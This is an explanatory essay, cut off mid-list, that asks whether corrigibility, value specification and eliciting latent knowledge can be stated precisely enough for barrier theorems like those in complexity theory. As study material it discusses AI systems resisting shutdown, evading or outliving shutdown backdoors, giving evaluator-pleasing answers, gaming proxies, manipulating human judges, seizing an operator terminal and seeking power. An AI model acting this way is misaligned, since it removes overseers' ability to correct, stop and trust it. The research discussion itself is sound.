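# Whether Alignment Problems Can Be Stated Precisely Enough for Barrier Theorems

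## What a barrier theorem is and what it requires

A barrier theorem is a proof that no method in a formally defined class can achieve a formally stated goal. A method outside the class might still achieve it. The best-known examples concern P versus NP, the most famous open question in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory solving problems takes. Researchers can use a barrier theorem to rule out a whole family of methods without trying each one.

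AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its long-standing problems include corrigibility (getting a system to accept shutdown and correction), value specification (giving it a goal that matches what people want) and eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK (getting it to report what it believes). Many proposed solutions have failed, and a theorem might explain why. Such a theorem would need an exact statement of the goal, called the target statement, and an exact definition of the methods it covers, called the technique class. Whether anyone can supply both for alignment is an open question. Complexity theorists did so in their own field, though more slowly and with more revision than textbooks suggest.

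### P versus NP and relativization

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Aaronson (2016), in *P =? NP*, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements. Checking whether the finished pieces form a rectangle is easy, but trying the arrangements one by one would take until the end of the universe. Every problem in P is also in NP. The open question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, so that any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin posed it in the early 1970s, and most computer scientists believe the answer is no. According to *Feasibilism,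 Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), nobody has a proof yet.

The obvious tool at the time was diagonalization. One lists all the machines of some kind, runs each on a different input, and defines the correct answer for that input as the opposite of the machine's output. Every machine on the list then gets the resulting problem wrong on at least one input. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had used the method in the 1960s to prove that some problems solvable in exponential time lie outside P.

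*Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) gave a strong reason to think that diagonalization would not settle P versus NP. The paper uses oracles, which are black boxes that answer questions of one fixed kind in a single step. A machine with an oracle for a set of strings X can write down a string and learn in one step whether it belongs to X. P relative to X is the set of problems that polynomial-time machines can solve with this oracle, and NP relative to X is defined the same way for nondeterministic machines. A proof relativizes if it stays valid when every machine in it has the same oracle. Most proofs of the period relativized because they only made one machine simulate another step by step, and if the simulated machine consults an oracle, the simulating machine can consult it too.

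The paper constructs an oracle A under which P equals NP. A can be any problem that is complete for polynomial space, meaning a hardest problem among those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time machine with access to A can solve every polynomial-space problem by translating it into a question for A. An NP machine with access to A can solve no more than this, because a machine with polynomial memory can compute A's answers itself, and Walter Savitch had already proved that the ability to guess adds no power when the only limit is polynomial memory. So with access to A, P and NP both equal the class of polynomial-space problems.

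For the opposite case the paper builds an oracle B under which P and NP differ. Take the problem "given a string of length n, does B contain any string of that length?" An NP machine guesses a string and checks it with one query. A deterministic machine has to search among 2ⁿ candidates. Baker and his colleagues fill B in stages, one for each polynomial-time machine:

1. Pick a length n so large that the machine's step limit is below 2ⁿ, and longer than any string that earlier stages touched.
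2. Run the machine on an input of n zeros, with B as it stands so far.
3. If the machine accepts, put no string of length n into B. If it rejects, add the first string of length n that it did not query. One must exist, because the machine had too few steps to query them all.

Either way, the machine gives a wrong answer on that input, and later stages use lengths too great to change that answer. Therefore, no polynomial-time machine with oracle B solves the problem.

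No relativizing proof can settle whether P equals NP. A relativizing proof that they differ would also hold relative to oracle A, where they are equal, and a relativizing proof that they are equal would also hold relative to oracle B, where they differ.

Yet the paper doesn't formally define a relativizing proof. Baker and colleagues call their result "further evidence" of the question's difficulty and say only that ordinary diagonalization seems unlikely to be adequate. The target statement was exact from the start, but the technique class was only a description that any specialist would recognize. According to Aaronson, Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani later made that description exact by listing axioms about which problems a complexity class contains and which operations it is closed under. A relativizing proof is then one that uses only these axioms about the classes,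 and P ≠ NP is independent of them.

Whether the theorem holds also depends on a small choice in the formal set-up, namely how a machine consults its oracle. If the machine has to read through the oracle's strings in order on a tape, the constructions above no longer work. The 1975 paper credits Paul Morris with observing that in this model P = NP would imply equality under every oracle. Constructing an oracle that separated the classes would therefore prove P ≠ NP, and the barrier would no longer exist.

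### Natural proofs and algebrization

Partly because of relativization, researchers turned in the 1980s to circuits, fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. If some NP problem needs circuits whose size grows faster than every polynomial, then P ≠ NP. *Natural Proofs* (Razborov and Rudich, 1999), whose result dates from the early 1990s, examined how arguments for such lower bounds work. A typical argument picks out a property of functions, shows that no function with small circuits has it, and shows that the function of interest does. Razborov and Rudich call the property natural if it satisfies two conditions. Constructivity requires that a computer can decide whether a function has the property in time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table, the list of its outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs. Largeness requires that a randomly chosen function has the property with probability at least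 one over a polynomial in 2ⁿ. Usefulness, a third condition that the lower bound needs anyway, requires that every function with the property lack polynomial-size circuits.

The three conditions cannot all hold if there are pseudorandom generators that only a near-exponentially large circuit can break, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Such a generator can be used to build functions that have small circuits but look random to every feasible test. A natural property would be a feasible test that distinguishes these functions from truly random ones, because by largeness it holds for a fair share of the random functions and by usefulness it holds for none of the pseudorandom ones. So if the assumption is right, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs superpolynomial circuits. Aaronson stresses the irony that a natural proof that certain problems are hard would also provide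 an algorithm that makes them easier. For one problem, the discrete logarithm, Razborov and Rudich prove without any assumption that no natural proof can establish an exponential lower bound on the size of its circuits.

Razborov and Rudich define "natural property" exactly, but they describe a natural proof as one that contains such a property "more or less explicitly", which they concede is hard to formalize. They therefore read every theorem about natural proofs as a theorem about natural properties. This makes the theorems precise, but the claim that real proofs always contain such a property remains imprecise.

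By the 2000s some results avoided both barriers. They relied on arithmetization, a technique that turns a logical formula into a low-degree polynomial by replacing its gates with arithmetic operations over a larger number system. Such a proof uses the formula's inner structure and need not relativize. In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson (2008) extended the oracle model to cover these proofs. Alongside a yes-or-no oracle A, they consider its low-degree extension, a polynomial that agrees with A wherever A gives an answer and can also take values in between. A proof that one class lies inside another algebrizes if it still holds when machines of the larger class may query the extension and those of the smaller class only A. For a proof that one class does not lie inside another, the roles are reversed. Aaronson and Wigderson show that the known non-relativizing results based on arithmetization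 all algebrize, and that no algebrizing proof can settle P versus NP. Research on algebrization continues, for example in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025).

### The common pattern

According to Aaronson and Wigderson, researchers arrived at the earlier barriers by finding a property that almost all techniques tried until then shared, and proving that no technique with that property could work. These barriers have four parts in common: a target statement, a class of techniques, a property that every technique in the class shares, and a case in which that property holds and the target fails.

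| Barrier | Target statement | Technique class | Shared property | Case where the target fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativization | P ≠ NP | Relativizing proofs | Validity under every oracle | An oracle under which P = NP |
| Natural proofs | Some NP problem lacks polynomial-size circuits | Proofs that use a natural property | A feasible test that many random functions pass | Pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but look random to such a test |
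| Algebrization | P ≠ NP | Algebrizing proofs | Validity under every oracle and its low-degree extension | An oracle and extension under which P = NP |

The last column is the most important, and Aaronson's recipe for filling it in is to ask what else the approach would prove if it succeeded. If any of those further statements is false, the approach cannot succeed. Applying this recipe requires knowing exactly what the members of the class have in common, so a loose description such as "the usual methods" is not enough.

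People easily confuse barrier theorems with other negative results, such as counterexamples. A counterexample refutes one proposal but doesn't show that other methods fail. For example, always taking the largest coin that fits is not always the way to pay a sum with the fewest coins. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, this rule pays a sum of 6 with three coins (4, 1 and 1), although two coins of 3 would do.

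A lower bound on resources limits how efficiently a goal can be reached but leaves the goal achievable. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every yes-or-no function of n variables needs a circuit of at least about 2ⁿ/n gates. Every such function has a circuit of roughly that size, so the theorem limits how small the circuits can be without making any function impossible to compute. The distinction between lower bounds and barrier theorems can blur when a resource limit is part of the goal. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution, a simple system for proving logical formulas contradictory, needs exponentially many steps to prove that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with only one pigeon per hole. This result is a barrier against resolution if the goal is a short proof, but only a lower bound if a proof of any length will do.

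An impossibility theorem rules out every method, under its stated assumptions. The standard example is the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Given a supposed decider, one can build a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. The lecture notes *Complexity relative to an oracle* point out that machines with an oracle for the halting problem can solve the original problem but, by the same argument, cannot solve the halting problem for machines with that oracle.

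A barrier theorem is weaker than an impossibility theorem. The relativization barrier, for example, is compatible with P ≠ NP being both true and provable. Usage varies, however. *Who's Afraid of Natural Proofs?* (2009), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, puts results of the form "you cannot solve problem X by method Y" under the heading of "impossibility proofs". The difference matters in practice for alignment, because an impossibility theorem forces a researcher to give up the goal or one of the assumptions, whereas a barrier theorem only requires a change of methods.

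### From ways of proving to ways of building

The technique classes discussed so far consist of proof methods. A barrier limits how mathematicians can find out whether P ≠ NP, but has no effect on whether it is true. In alignment, the class usually consists of ways to train or design a system, and the goal is for the system to have some property. A barrier theorem there would limit what engineers can build, or at least what they can build with a guarantee that it has the property.

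The closest mathematical relative is therefore the black-box separation in cryptography, which concerns constructions. Impagliazzo and Rudich's *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (1990) studies secret-key agreement, in which two parties who share no secret at the outset talk over a public line and end up with a common key that an eavesdropper who hears every word cannot work out. Cryptographers knew how to do this with trapdoor functions, which are hard to invert without a hidden piece of information. They had failed to do it with something weaker, a one-way permutation, which rearranges the strings of each length in a way that is easy to compute and hard to undo.

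Impagliazzo and Rudich gave all parties an oracle for a randomly chosen permutation, which is one-way in the strongest possible sense. They proved that if P = NP, no key-agreement protocol is secure in this setting.

The attack is easiest to understand without the permutation. If P = NP, Eve can take the public conversation and randomly pick one of the runs of Alice's program that would have produced it. Alice's actual run is also a random one among those runs, so Eve finds Bob's key exactly as often as Alice does. With the permutation, Eve can no longer sample this freely, because that would amount to inverting it, so the paper proves weaker results in place of perfect sampling.

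It follows that anyone who built key agreement from a one-way permutation used only as a black box, and proved it secure, would also have proved P ≠ NP. By combining the random permutation with an oracle that makes P equal to NP, Impagliazzo and Rudich also obtained a world in which one-way permutations exist but secure key agreement does not. Digital signatures, private-key encryption and coin flipping by telephone remain possible in that world, so the result separates key agreement from these tasks without ruling out cryptography in general.

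The strength of the result depends on what "black-box" means. *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives* (Reingold, Trevisan and Vadhan, 2004) distinguishes a setting in which a black-box construction would imply P ≠ NP from a more constrained one in which such a construction is unconditionally impossible. Both settings clearly limit the class to constructions that may use the permutation's outputs but not the code that computes them. A training method that judges an AI system only by its answers is similarly restricted, so the comparison with alignment is more than a loose analogy.

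The separation also shows how modest a barrier theorem's conclusion can be. Cryptographers widely believe that one-way permutations and secure key agreement both exist in the real world. The theorem excludes only a general way to build key agreement from any one-way permutation. Similarly, a barrier theorem about a training method might exclude a worst-case guarantee, one that holds in every situation the assumptions allow, and particular runs of the method could still turn out well.

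### Three alignment problems and three tests

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept shutdown and correction without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. A system that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or changes the goal, so the goal itself can give the system a reason to interfere with the off switch, even if its reasoning contains no error. Rewarding the system for being switched off does not obviously help, because the system may then provoke its own shutdown.

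Value specification is the problem of giving a system a goal that matches what people want. People cannot write down everything they care about, so designers use a stand-in, such as a score, a set of rules, or a record of human choices. A cleaning robot scored on leaving no visible dirt can do well by pushing the dirt under a carpet. The stand-in may match people's wishes in every case the designers considered but diverge from them in other cases.

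ELK is the problem of training a system to report what it believes, including about facts that its trainers cannot check. Suppose a system monitoring a chemical plant has detected a leak that the operators' instruments don't show. If training rewards answers that the operators judge correct, the system is rewarded for answering "no leak". The danger is that training produces an evaluation simulator, a system that gives the answer its evaluator would mark as true. Its answers match an honest system's exactly when the evaluator is right.

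Someone has to turn this ordinary language into a target statement before a theorem can apply. The value of the result then depends on fidelity, coverage and escape.

Fidelity is how well the target statement captures the informal problem. The same question arises for P versus NP, where "polynomial time" stands in imperfectly for "fast". An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as fast and one that takes 1.0000001ⁿ steps counts as slow, although the second is faster at every practical input size. Aaronson defends the definition on two grounds. First, polynomials are the smallest class of functions that contains the linear ones and is closed under addition, multiplication and composition, so fast procedures combine into fast procedures and the details of the machine do not matter. Second, most of the polynomial-time problems that people care about turn out to have algorithms with linear,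 quadratic or cubic running time. A definition of corrigibility needs similar support, from both theory and cases.

Coverage requires that the technique class contain the methods that people use or propose. Razborov and Rudich went through the known lower-bound proofs against general (non-monotone) circuits and argued that every one was natural, though in some cases they first had to find a suitable property buried in the argument. They also listed what fell outside the class, such as bounds for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. Coverage can also fail in less visible ways. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017), in *Affine Relativization*, observe that algebrization as first defined makes no sense for most types of statement, and that algebrizing results do not seem to be closed under basic logical operations. Someone could therefore conceivably combine two proofs with algebrizing conclusions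 and obtain a conclusion that does not algebrize.

An escape is a method outside the class that the theorem leaves open or points to. Diagonalization escapes the natural-proofs barrier because it relies on a special feature of one function, its ability to simulate a whole class of machines, rather than on properties of random functions. Impagliazzo and Rudich name the only general escape they knew of from their own theorem. It appears in an identification scheme by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, in which each person picks a secret string x, publishes f(x) for a one-way function f, and later proves that they know x without revealing it. This proof uses the actual circuit that computes f, so a black box for f is not enough, and the scheme does not relativize.

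## The main views on whether alignment problems can be stated precisely

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a target statement for corrigibility, value specification or ELK that keeps what makes the problem hard. Some are already writing such statements piece by piece. Others think that writing them is most of the problem, and that existing theorems are about substitute problems. Sceptics doubt that the concepts have sharp definitions. A more pragmatic group would leave the hardest concept undefined and prove theorems around it. Many people hold more than one of these views.

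### Stating the problem piece by piece

The most developed attempt is the learning-theoretic agenda of the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy (2023) compares the hoped-for result to a security proof in cryptography in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Such a proof reduces the question of whether a system is safe to whether a known list of assumptions holds. It can't make anyone certain of safety, because a user may still choose a birthday as a password. A long informal argument provides no such list, and any of its steps may hide an assumption. Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, adds that everyday words such as "goals" and "understanding" let everyone join the discussion but leave its questions intractable.

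The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives the simpler ones more weight. It updates these weights by the rules of probability as observations arrive, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful because it expresses mathematically each part of the informal idea of an agent that builds models of the world and plans with them.

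AIXI does as well as possible on average over all its hypotheses, but this guarantees little about how it does in any one world. Kosoy therefore wants a guarantee that covers every environment in some class, usually in the form of a regret bound. An agent's regret in an environment after T steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for that environment minus the agent's own. A regret bound is an upper bound on regret that holds for every environment in the class. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, so the agent has in effect learned what it needed to know. A formal desideratum like this replaces "the agent can learn this" with an exact statement that also gives the speed of learning. If a safety plan depends on an AI system learning human values, such a bound would show whether it can do so in a practical amount of time.

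A simple example shows that the desideratum cannot always be met. Suppose an agent must choose once between actions A and B. In one environment, A leads permanently to a state with reward 0 and B to a state with reward 1. In another, the two are swapped. The agent's observations before choosing are the same in both. If it chooses A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is pT in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no agent has a regret bound that grows more slowly than T over a class containing both environments.

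Kosoy blames the definition of the guarantee here, not the agent. Irreversible choices, which she calls traps, exist in the real world (jumping off a cliff is one), and no agent can learn about them safely by trial. But excluding traps is not enough to get the desired regret bound. Consider a terminal with an n-bit password. The agent enters one bit per step. A wrong password returns it to the start with no reward, and the right one lets it stay in a state with reward 1. Describing this environment takes only about n bits, and an agent that knows the password can reach any state from any other in about n steps. But in T = 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps, an agent can try at most 2ⁿ⁻¹/n of the 2ⁿ passwords, so it will almost certainly earn nothing and its regret will be close to T. For large n, this exceeds any bound that is polynomial in those two quantities and grows as some power of T below 1.

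Two further gaps in the theory are closer to everyday alignment worries. First, an agent cannot hold an exact model of a world that contains other agents who are modelling it, so the true environment usually lies outside the class for which the guarantee holds. Second, AIXI's reward depends on what it observes, whereas people care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria. Replacing the actual number with its expected value given the observations averages over many possible worlds, but the guarantee is supposed to concern one. A newer paper that Kosoy has posted, on regret bounds for robust decision making, makes progress on some of these problems. Its models assign each decision a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so a model can be right about part of the world without describing all of it.

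Kosoy relies on evidence rather than proof to judge whether a definition of this sort is the right one. For expected utility, she counts the theorems that derive it from simple axioms as evidence, but gives more weight to the theory built on it, from game theory to reinforcement learning. The case for defining "fast" as polynomial time is similar. Kosoy also says that most of the work remains to be done.

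Other researchers have formalized different parts of the problem. Some define an incentive to interfere with an off switch using causal diagrams, which are graphs that show what an agent's decision can influence. Aran Nayebi has proved theorems about both corrigibility and value specification. Together with Kosoy's results, this work is good evidence that parts of the problem can be stated exactly, but much weaker evidence that those statements combine into an exact statement of the whole problem. For example, a regret bound defines successful learning relative to some reward, and an agent with very low regret for the wrong reward would be highly capable but misaligned.

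### Writing the statement as most of the problem

Aaronson has worked on alignment since 2022, first at OpenAI and then with a group at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, he recalls that his OpenAI colleagues hoped to draw on celebrated theorems of complexity theory. One of them, IP = PSPACE, implies that a verifier with little computing power can question a much stronger, untrustworthy prover and reliably check its answer to any problem solvable with polynomial memory. A person supervising a superhuman AI would like to be in the verifier's position. But each of these theorems starts from a mathematical formalization of the claim that the verifier checks. Aaronson asks how anyone would formalize the claim that an AI "will be nice and will do what I want", and suggests that doing so may be something like 90% of the problem.

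Aaronson's discussion of backdoors shows how a theorem can address the wrong concept. Suppose developers hide a secret instruction in a model that makes it shut down. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for certain kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be undetectable, though others have since found technical problems in the paper. "Undetectable" has an exact meaning in cryptography, but safety requires a different property, that the model be unable to get rid of the backdoor. A model could wrap itself in code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor with the same goals and no backdoor, without ever finding the instruction. Aaronson suggests asking for a backdoor that the model can remove only by giving up capabilities it wants to keep, but he leaves open how to formalize that.

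Some alignment questions can be stated exactly, and he is enthusiastic about one that Paul Christiano proposed while at the Alignment Research Center. It concerns a neural network that turns 2n input bits into n numbers. An output counts as a catastrophe if all n numbers are negative. If the weights are random and each number is negative about half the time, independently of the others, then a given input causes a catastrophe with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so the expected number of catastrophes is about 2ⁿ. A network with none would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless something about its weights explained it. Christiano's No-Coincidence Conjecture is that such a network always has a short, efficiently checkable proof showing, with perhaps 99% confidence, that it is not just a random one.

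Aaronson is sceptical, since a network might avoid catastrophe for a reason too obscure for anyone to extract. He likes that the question has an answer, and that the answer would reveal something about how much people can learn by inspecting a network's weights. Stating the question properly took a paper, because with some choices of activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies, a random network computes nearly the same output for every input, which makes the question pointless. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar proved that, for random networks exponentially wider than they are deep, outputs on different inputs become uncorrelated exactly when the activation function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function fails this condition unless one subtracts a constant. The question could be made this precise because it uses "all outputs negative"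 in place of disaster, so nobody had to define disaster.

Aaronson (2023) prefers questions of this kind because, as he explains in *Reform AI Alignment*, he thinks scientific progress usually requires either empirical data or a clear mathematical theory to reveal researchers' mistakes. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, he said that quantum computing went for decades without large experiments but had an exact theory, while deep learning has had little theory but vast amounts of data. He thinks alignment had neither until language models began to supply data.

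A target statement can serve as the clear theory only if it is the right statement. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives a reason to think that an almost right one will often fail. Wentworth starts with a simple plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI system to bring about the good ones. The system will also pursue bad outcomes that people mislabel as good, and it may learn a goal that matches the labels in training but departs from them elsewhere. These errors may not matter much while the system is weak, but both become serious under strong optimization, because a proxy stops being a good proxy once someone optimizes for it (Goodhart's law). As Wentworth tells it, a Soviet factory made tiny useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and huge useless ones when they rewarded total weight.

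Wentworth disputes the conclusion, which many people draw, that every formal target must fail in this way. His counterexample is a device that leaks radio signals. Its designers could require that the leaked signal have zero correlation with the secret signals inside. This requirement is exact but inadequate, because correlation detects only linear relationships. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X², their correlation is zero, yet Y reveals whether X is 0, and a clever eavesdropper can exploit this kind of dependence. If the designers instead require zero mutual information, the two signals are statistically independent, and even a clever eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secret signals from the leak. Wentworth calls a definition that holds up against such exploitation the "True Name" of a concept, and he thinks alignment needs True Names for concepts such as goals,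 optimization and human values.

Zero correlation is as precise a condition as zero mutual information, so the example shows that precision alone is not enough. Small errors do little harm if they stay small in every situation, so an engineer's inability to confirm that mutual information is exactly zero matters less than it may seem. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, then the option that maximizes the proxy has a true value at most 2ε below that of the best option. The chosen option's true value is at least its proxy score minus ε, its proxy score is at least the best option's proxy score, and the best option's proxy score is at most ε below its true value. Goodhart's law applies when a proxy that fits well in familiar situations fits badly in the ones that optimization reaches.

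Wentworth's argument shows that some informal concepts have robust definitions, but it cannot show that "what people want" is one of them. A leaking radio also has a much simpler relation to its designers' wishes than an AI system has to humanity's.

### Concepts without sharp edges

A more sceptical view is that there may be no precise statement to find. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki entry on this dispute, traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who used it in September 2018 for a mindset he wanted to question, in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum has an exact equation. Evolutionary fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple formula for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole body,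 the genes and the surroundings. Ngo thinks intelligence is probably more like fitness, because human brains are messy and so are neural networks, the closest thing to them that anyone has built.

Ngo extends the doubt to values. A friend told him that accepting contradictions among one's moral intuitions is like accepting the intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). Ngo answered that morality is more like taste in food, where people can live with some inconsistency. He also suspects that there is no canonical way to make a person much smarter. If so, "what this person would want after enough reflection" has many possible meanings and there is no basis for choosing among them, so a target statement for value specification that relied on this phrase would be arbitrary.

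A corrigible system must not manipulate people. The May 2026 essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that it is very difficult to draw a principled line between manipulation and good advice that changes someone's goals, because people's goals are partly undetermined and open to influence. By contrast, Alex Turner, writing as turntrout, argues that a conceptually simple property underlies corrigibility, and he represents it mathematically. He notes that people use "corrigibility" for several things, including having no incentive to prevent shutdown, allowing for one's own flaws and leaving humans with their power, and he argues that all of these are correlates of that one property.

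Some readers objected to Ngo's comparison because fitness can be defined precisely, as the expected number of an organism's descendants, and biologists have built mathematical theories on it. Ngo answered that a criterion for measuring something is not a model of how it works. The abstract theory of evolution might establish, for example, that species adapt faster when they have predators. He thinks equally general truths about intelligence would do little to make an AI system safe.

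Barrier theorems, though, depend on the criterion for solving a problem. One reply on Ngo's side was that algorithms become more complicated as they improve. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and the methods that need only about n²·⁸ or n²·⁴ steps are progressively harder to describe. But the problem they solve can still be stated in one line, and theorists can study what any algorithm for it must do. Intelligence can therefore be messy even if its target is stated exactly. The manipulation problem is a greater threat to barrier theorems than the general messiness of minds, because it lacks a criterion.

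In another exchange, a defender of the mathematical approach pointed out that astronomers who insisted on a simple law for the planets had the wrong law, circular motion, but their successors found the right one. Ngo replied that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalize, and that people who study what makes others happy have to proceed by experiment. Neither analogy settles much, because the dispute is about which of these subjects alignment resembles.

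Several participants also denied that their work depended on realism in Ngo's sense. They studied the foundations of agency because they were confused about agency and thought the confusion dangerous. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, riceissa (2020) tried to sort out the debate as it applied to "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD), a programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. riceissa found it unclear what the two sides disagreed about, so the post described several possible worlds, each with its own case for the research and its own objections. Some people who had argued at length about realism later concluded that they had meant different things by the word.

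### Leaving human judgement undefined

A theorem does not need a definition of everything it mentions. Let H be a function that takes a question and returns the answer a careful person would give. A theorem could then show that a certain procedure, which consults H a limited number of times, reaches a certain goal for every possible H, so nobody has to specify H. Complexity theorists call such a function an oracle, and researchers who study debate between AI systems use one to represent human judgement. A theorem about ELK likewise does not need a complete account of what people value.

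This approach is attractive because a positive theorem that holds for every H also holds for the actual one, whatever it turns out to be. A negative theorem is usually narrower. If its proof uses a specially built H, as the relativization barrier uses specially built oracles, it rules out only a guarantee for every H, and a training method might still work with real human judgement.

People who otherwise demand full definitions accept some version of this. Wentworth allows that researchers might define a "pointer" to human values instead of the values themselves. In an efficient market, for example, buyers and sellers determine what makes a good nail, and nobody needs to write it down. Aaronson told Filan that a field without data or a full theory should break off pieces for which it has at least one of the two, as string theorists have done with some success. One piece he suggests is the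 "grue" problem, which he calls a much simpler relative of deceptive alignment (the worry that a system behaves well only until it is out of training). An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so a theory of learning has to explain why a learner settles on green. Aaronson thinks the explanation is a preference for sparse solutions, which network designs and training methods encourage.

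However, treating judgement as a black box ignores how questioning can affect it. An oracle in complexity theory always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas people's answers can change with repetition and the order of questions. If an AI system chooses the questions and their wording, it can influence the judgement that is supposed to check it, and the difficulty of separating advice from manipulation returns. Letting H depend on the whole preceding conversation restores exactness, but the theorem then holds for a manipulated H as much as for a sound one, and excluding the manipulated ones requires the missing definition of manipulation.

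Pointers have a similar weakness. If developers define the person in charge as whoever types at a certain terminal, a system can satisfy the definition by seizing the terminal. So the partial approach is strongest where the system has little control over how people form their judgements, such as when they answer a fixed set of questions before training begins.

### What different fields expect from a definition

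Part of the disagreement comes from researchers' academic training. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, contrasts the textbook picture of science, in which a theory must fit observations and predict new ones, with that of mathematics, in which theorems follow from axioms that need not reflect anything real. His subtitle describes the study of agents as neither. Someone with a scientific background will want a definition of corrigibility to predict how systems behave, and an engineer will want it to help build a corrigible system. Both expectations assume that there is a system to test. For a long time, alignment researchers could reply that the dangerous systems did not exist yet and that the first failure might leave no chance to try again. That reply is somewhat weaker now that researchers can test language models, though results on today's models may not carry over to much more capable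 ones.

Theoretical computer scientists are used to learning from definitions they know are imperfect. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimization problems with linear constraints, takes exponentially many steps on its worst inputs but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the mismatch by averaging the running time over small random changes to each input, which showed that the bad cases are rare and isolated. They changed the formal question so that its answer matched experience. Someone from this tradition would see a first definition of corrigibility that gives absurd results as a normal stage of the work, though others may see it as proof that the project was misguided.

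The same tradition affects how people read arguments such as Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Taken literally, the thesis is false at the margins, since some goals require a minimum of competence to hold. A complexity theorist can still use it as an informal barrier. Anyone who argues from intelligence alone that a sufficiently intelligent system will be well-intentioned has to explain how the argument gets past the thesis. Unlike relativization, the thesis has no formal definition of the arguments it excludes. A computer scientist may ask only whether it still blocks the arguments it was meant to block, and not look for counterexamples to the literal claim as a philosopher might.

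### The cruxes

Much of the dispute is about whether a formal target keeps the hard part of the problem. For example, the requirement "build the preferences of an arbitrary person into a smarter machine" would arguably be met by a machine that scanned a person's brain, simulated it and gave the simulation extra time to think. Nobody can build such a machine, and the requirement leaves out the difficulty that worries researchers, which is getting a machine to learn preferences without damaging them or taking control. Theorems about power-seeking can be checked in a similar way. Turner and colleagues showed that in environments with certain symmetries, if one takes any goal and permutes which outcomes it rewards, most of the resulting goals favour gaining power. Counting goals this way doesn't show how likely developers are to pick them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*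 challenges arguments for AI risk that rest on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Kosoy and Wentworth expect that repeated correction will produce targets that survive such checks, and Ngo's position gives reasons to doubt it. The question can only be settled by examining particular definitions, and the answer may differ between corrigibility and value specification.

Another point of disagreement is whether the class of techniques a barrier theorem covers includes methods people actually use. The exact results so far tend to concern simplified settings. According to Kosoy, the cases in which an agent can provably come close to optimal behaviour in polynomial time exclude traps, and when traps are allowed, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). Aaronson and Dunbar's theorem requires random networks exponentially wider than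 they are deep, and no working model fits that description. Barrier theorems have an advantage here because they can cover all methods that share a property, such as judging a system only by its answers. A great many training methods share that property, however messy their networks are.

People also differ on whether such theorems change what researchers do. In the debate that riceissa summarized, critics held that an imprecise theory can guide work directly connected to it but cannot support further layers of theory or engineering. By that standard, a clear answer to "why not just unplug it?" is useful even without much mathematics, because it concerns dangerous AI directly, whereas a theory of ideal rationality is several steps removed from any system that people will build. David Manheim, commenting on the post, rejected part of this distinction between precise and imprecise theories.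 Kosoy thinks a theory can also influence practice through its concepts, as the concepts of heat and entropy help engineers reason about engines even when they calculate nothing. A more direct test of a barrier theorem's influence is whether researchers who learn of it give up a method they would otherwise have pursued.

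## Corrigibility as a formal target

Corrigibility is a good test case for these disagreements because researchers have already defined it precisely and proved theorems about their definitions. But the definitions differ, and a theorem about one doesn't always hold for another.

### Four target statements

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015) with an informal definition in four parts. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they have broken. When it modifies itself or builds other systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

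Their formal work used a narrower list, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases as five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
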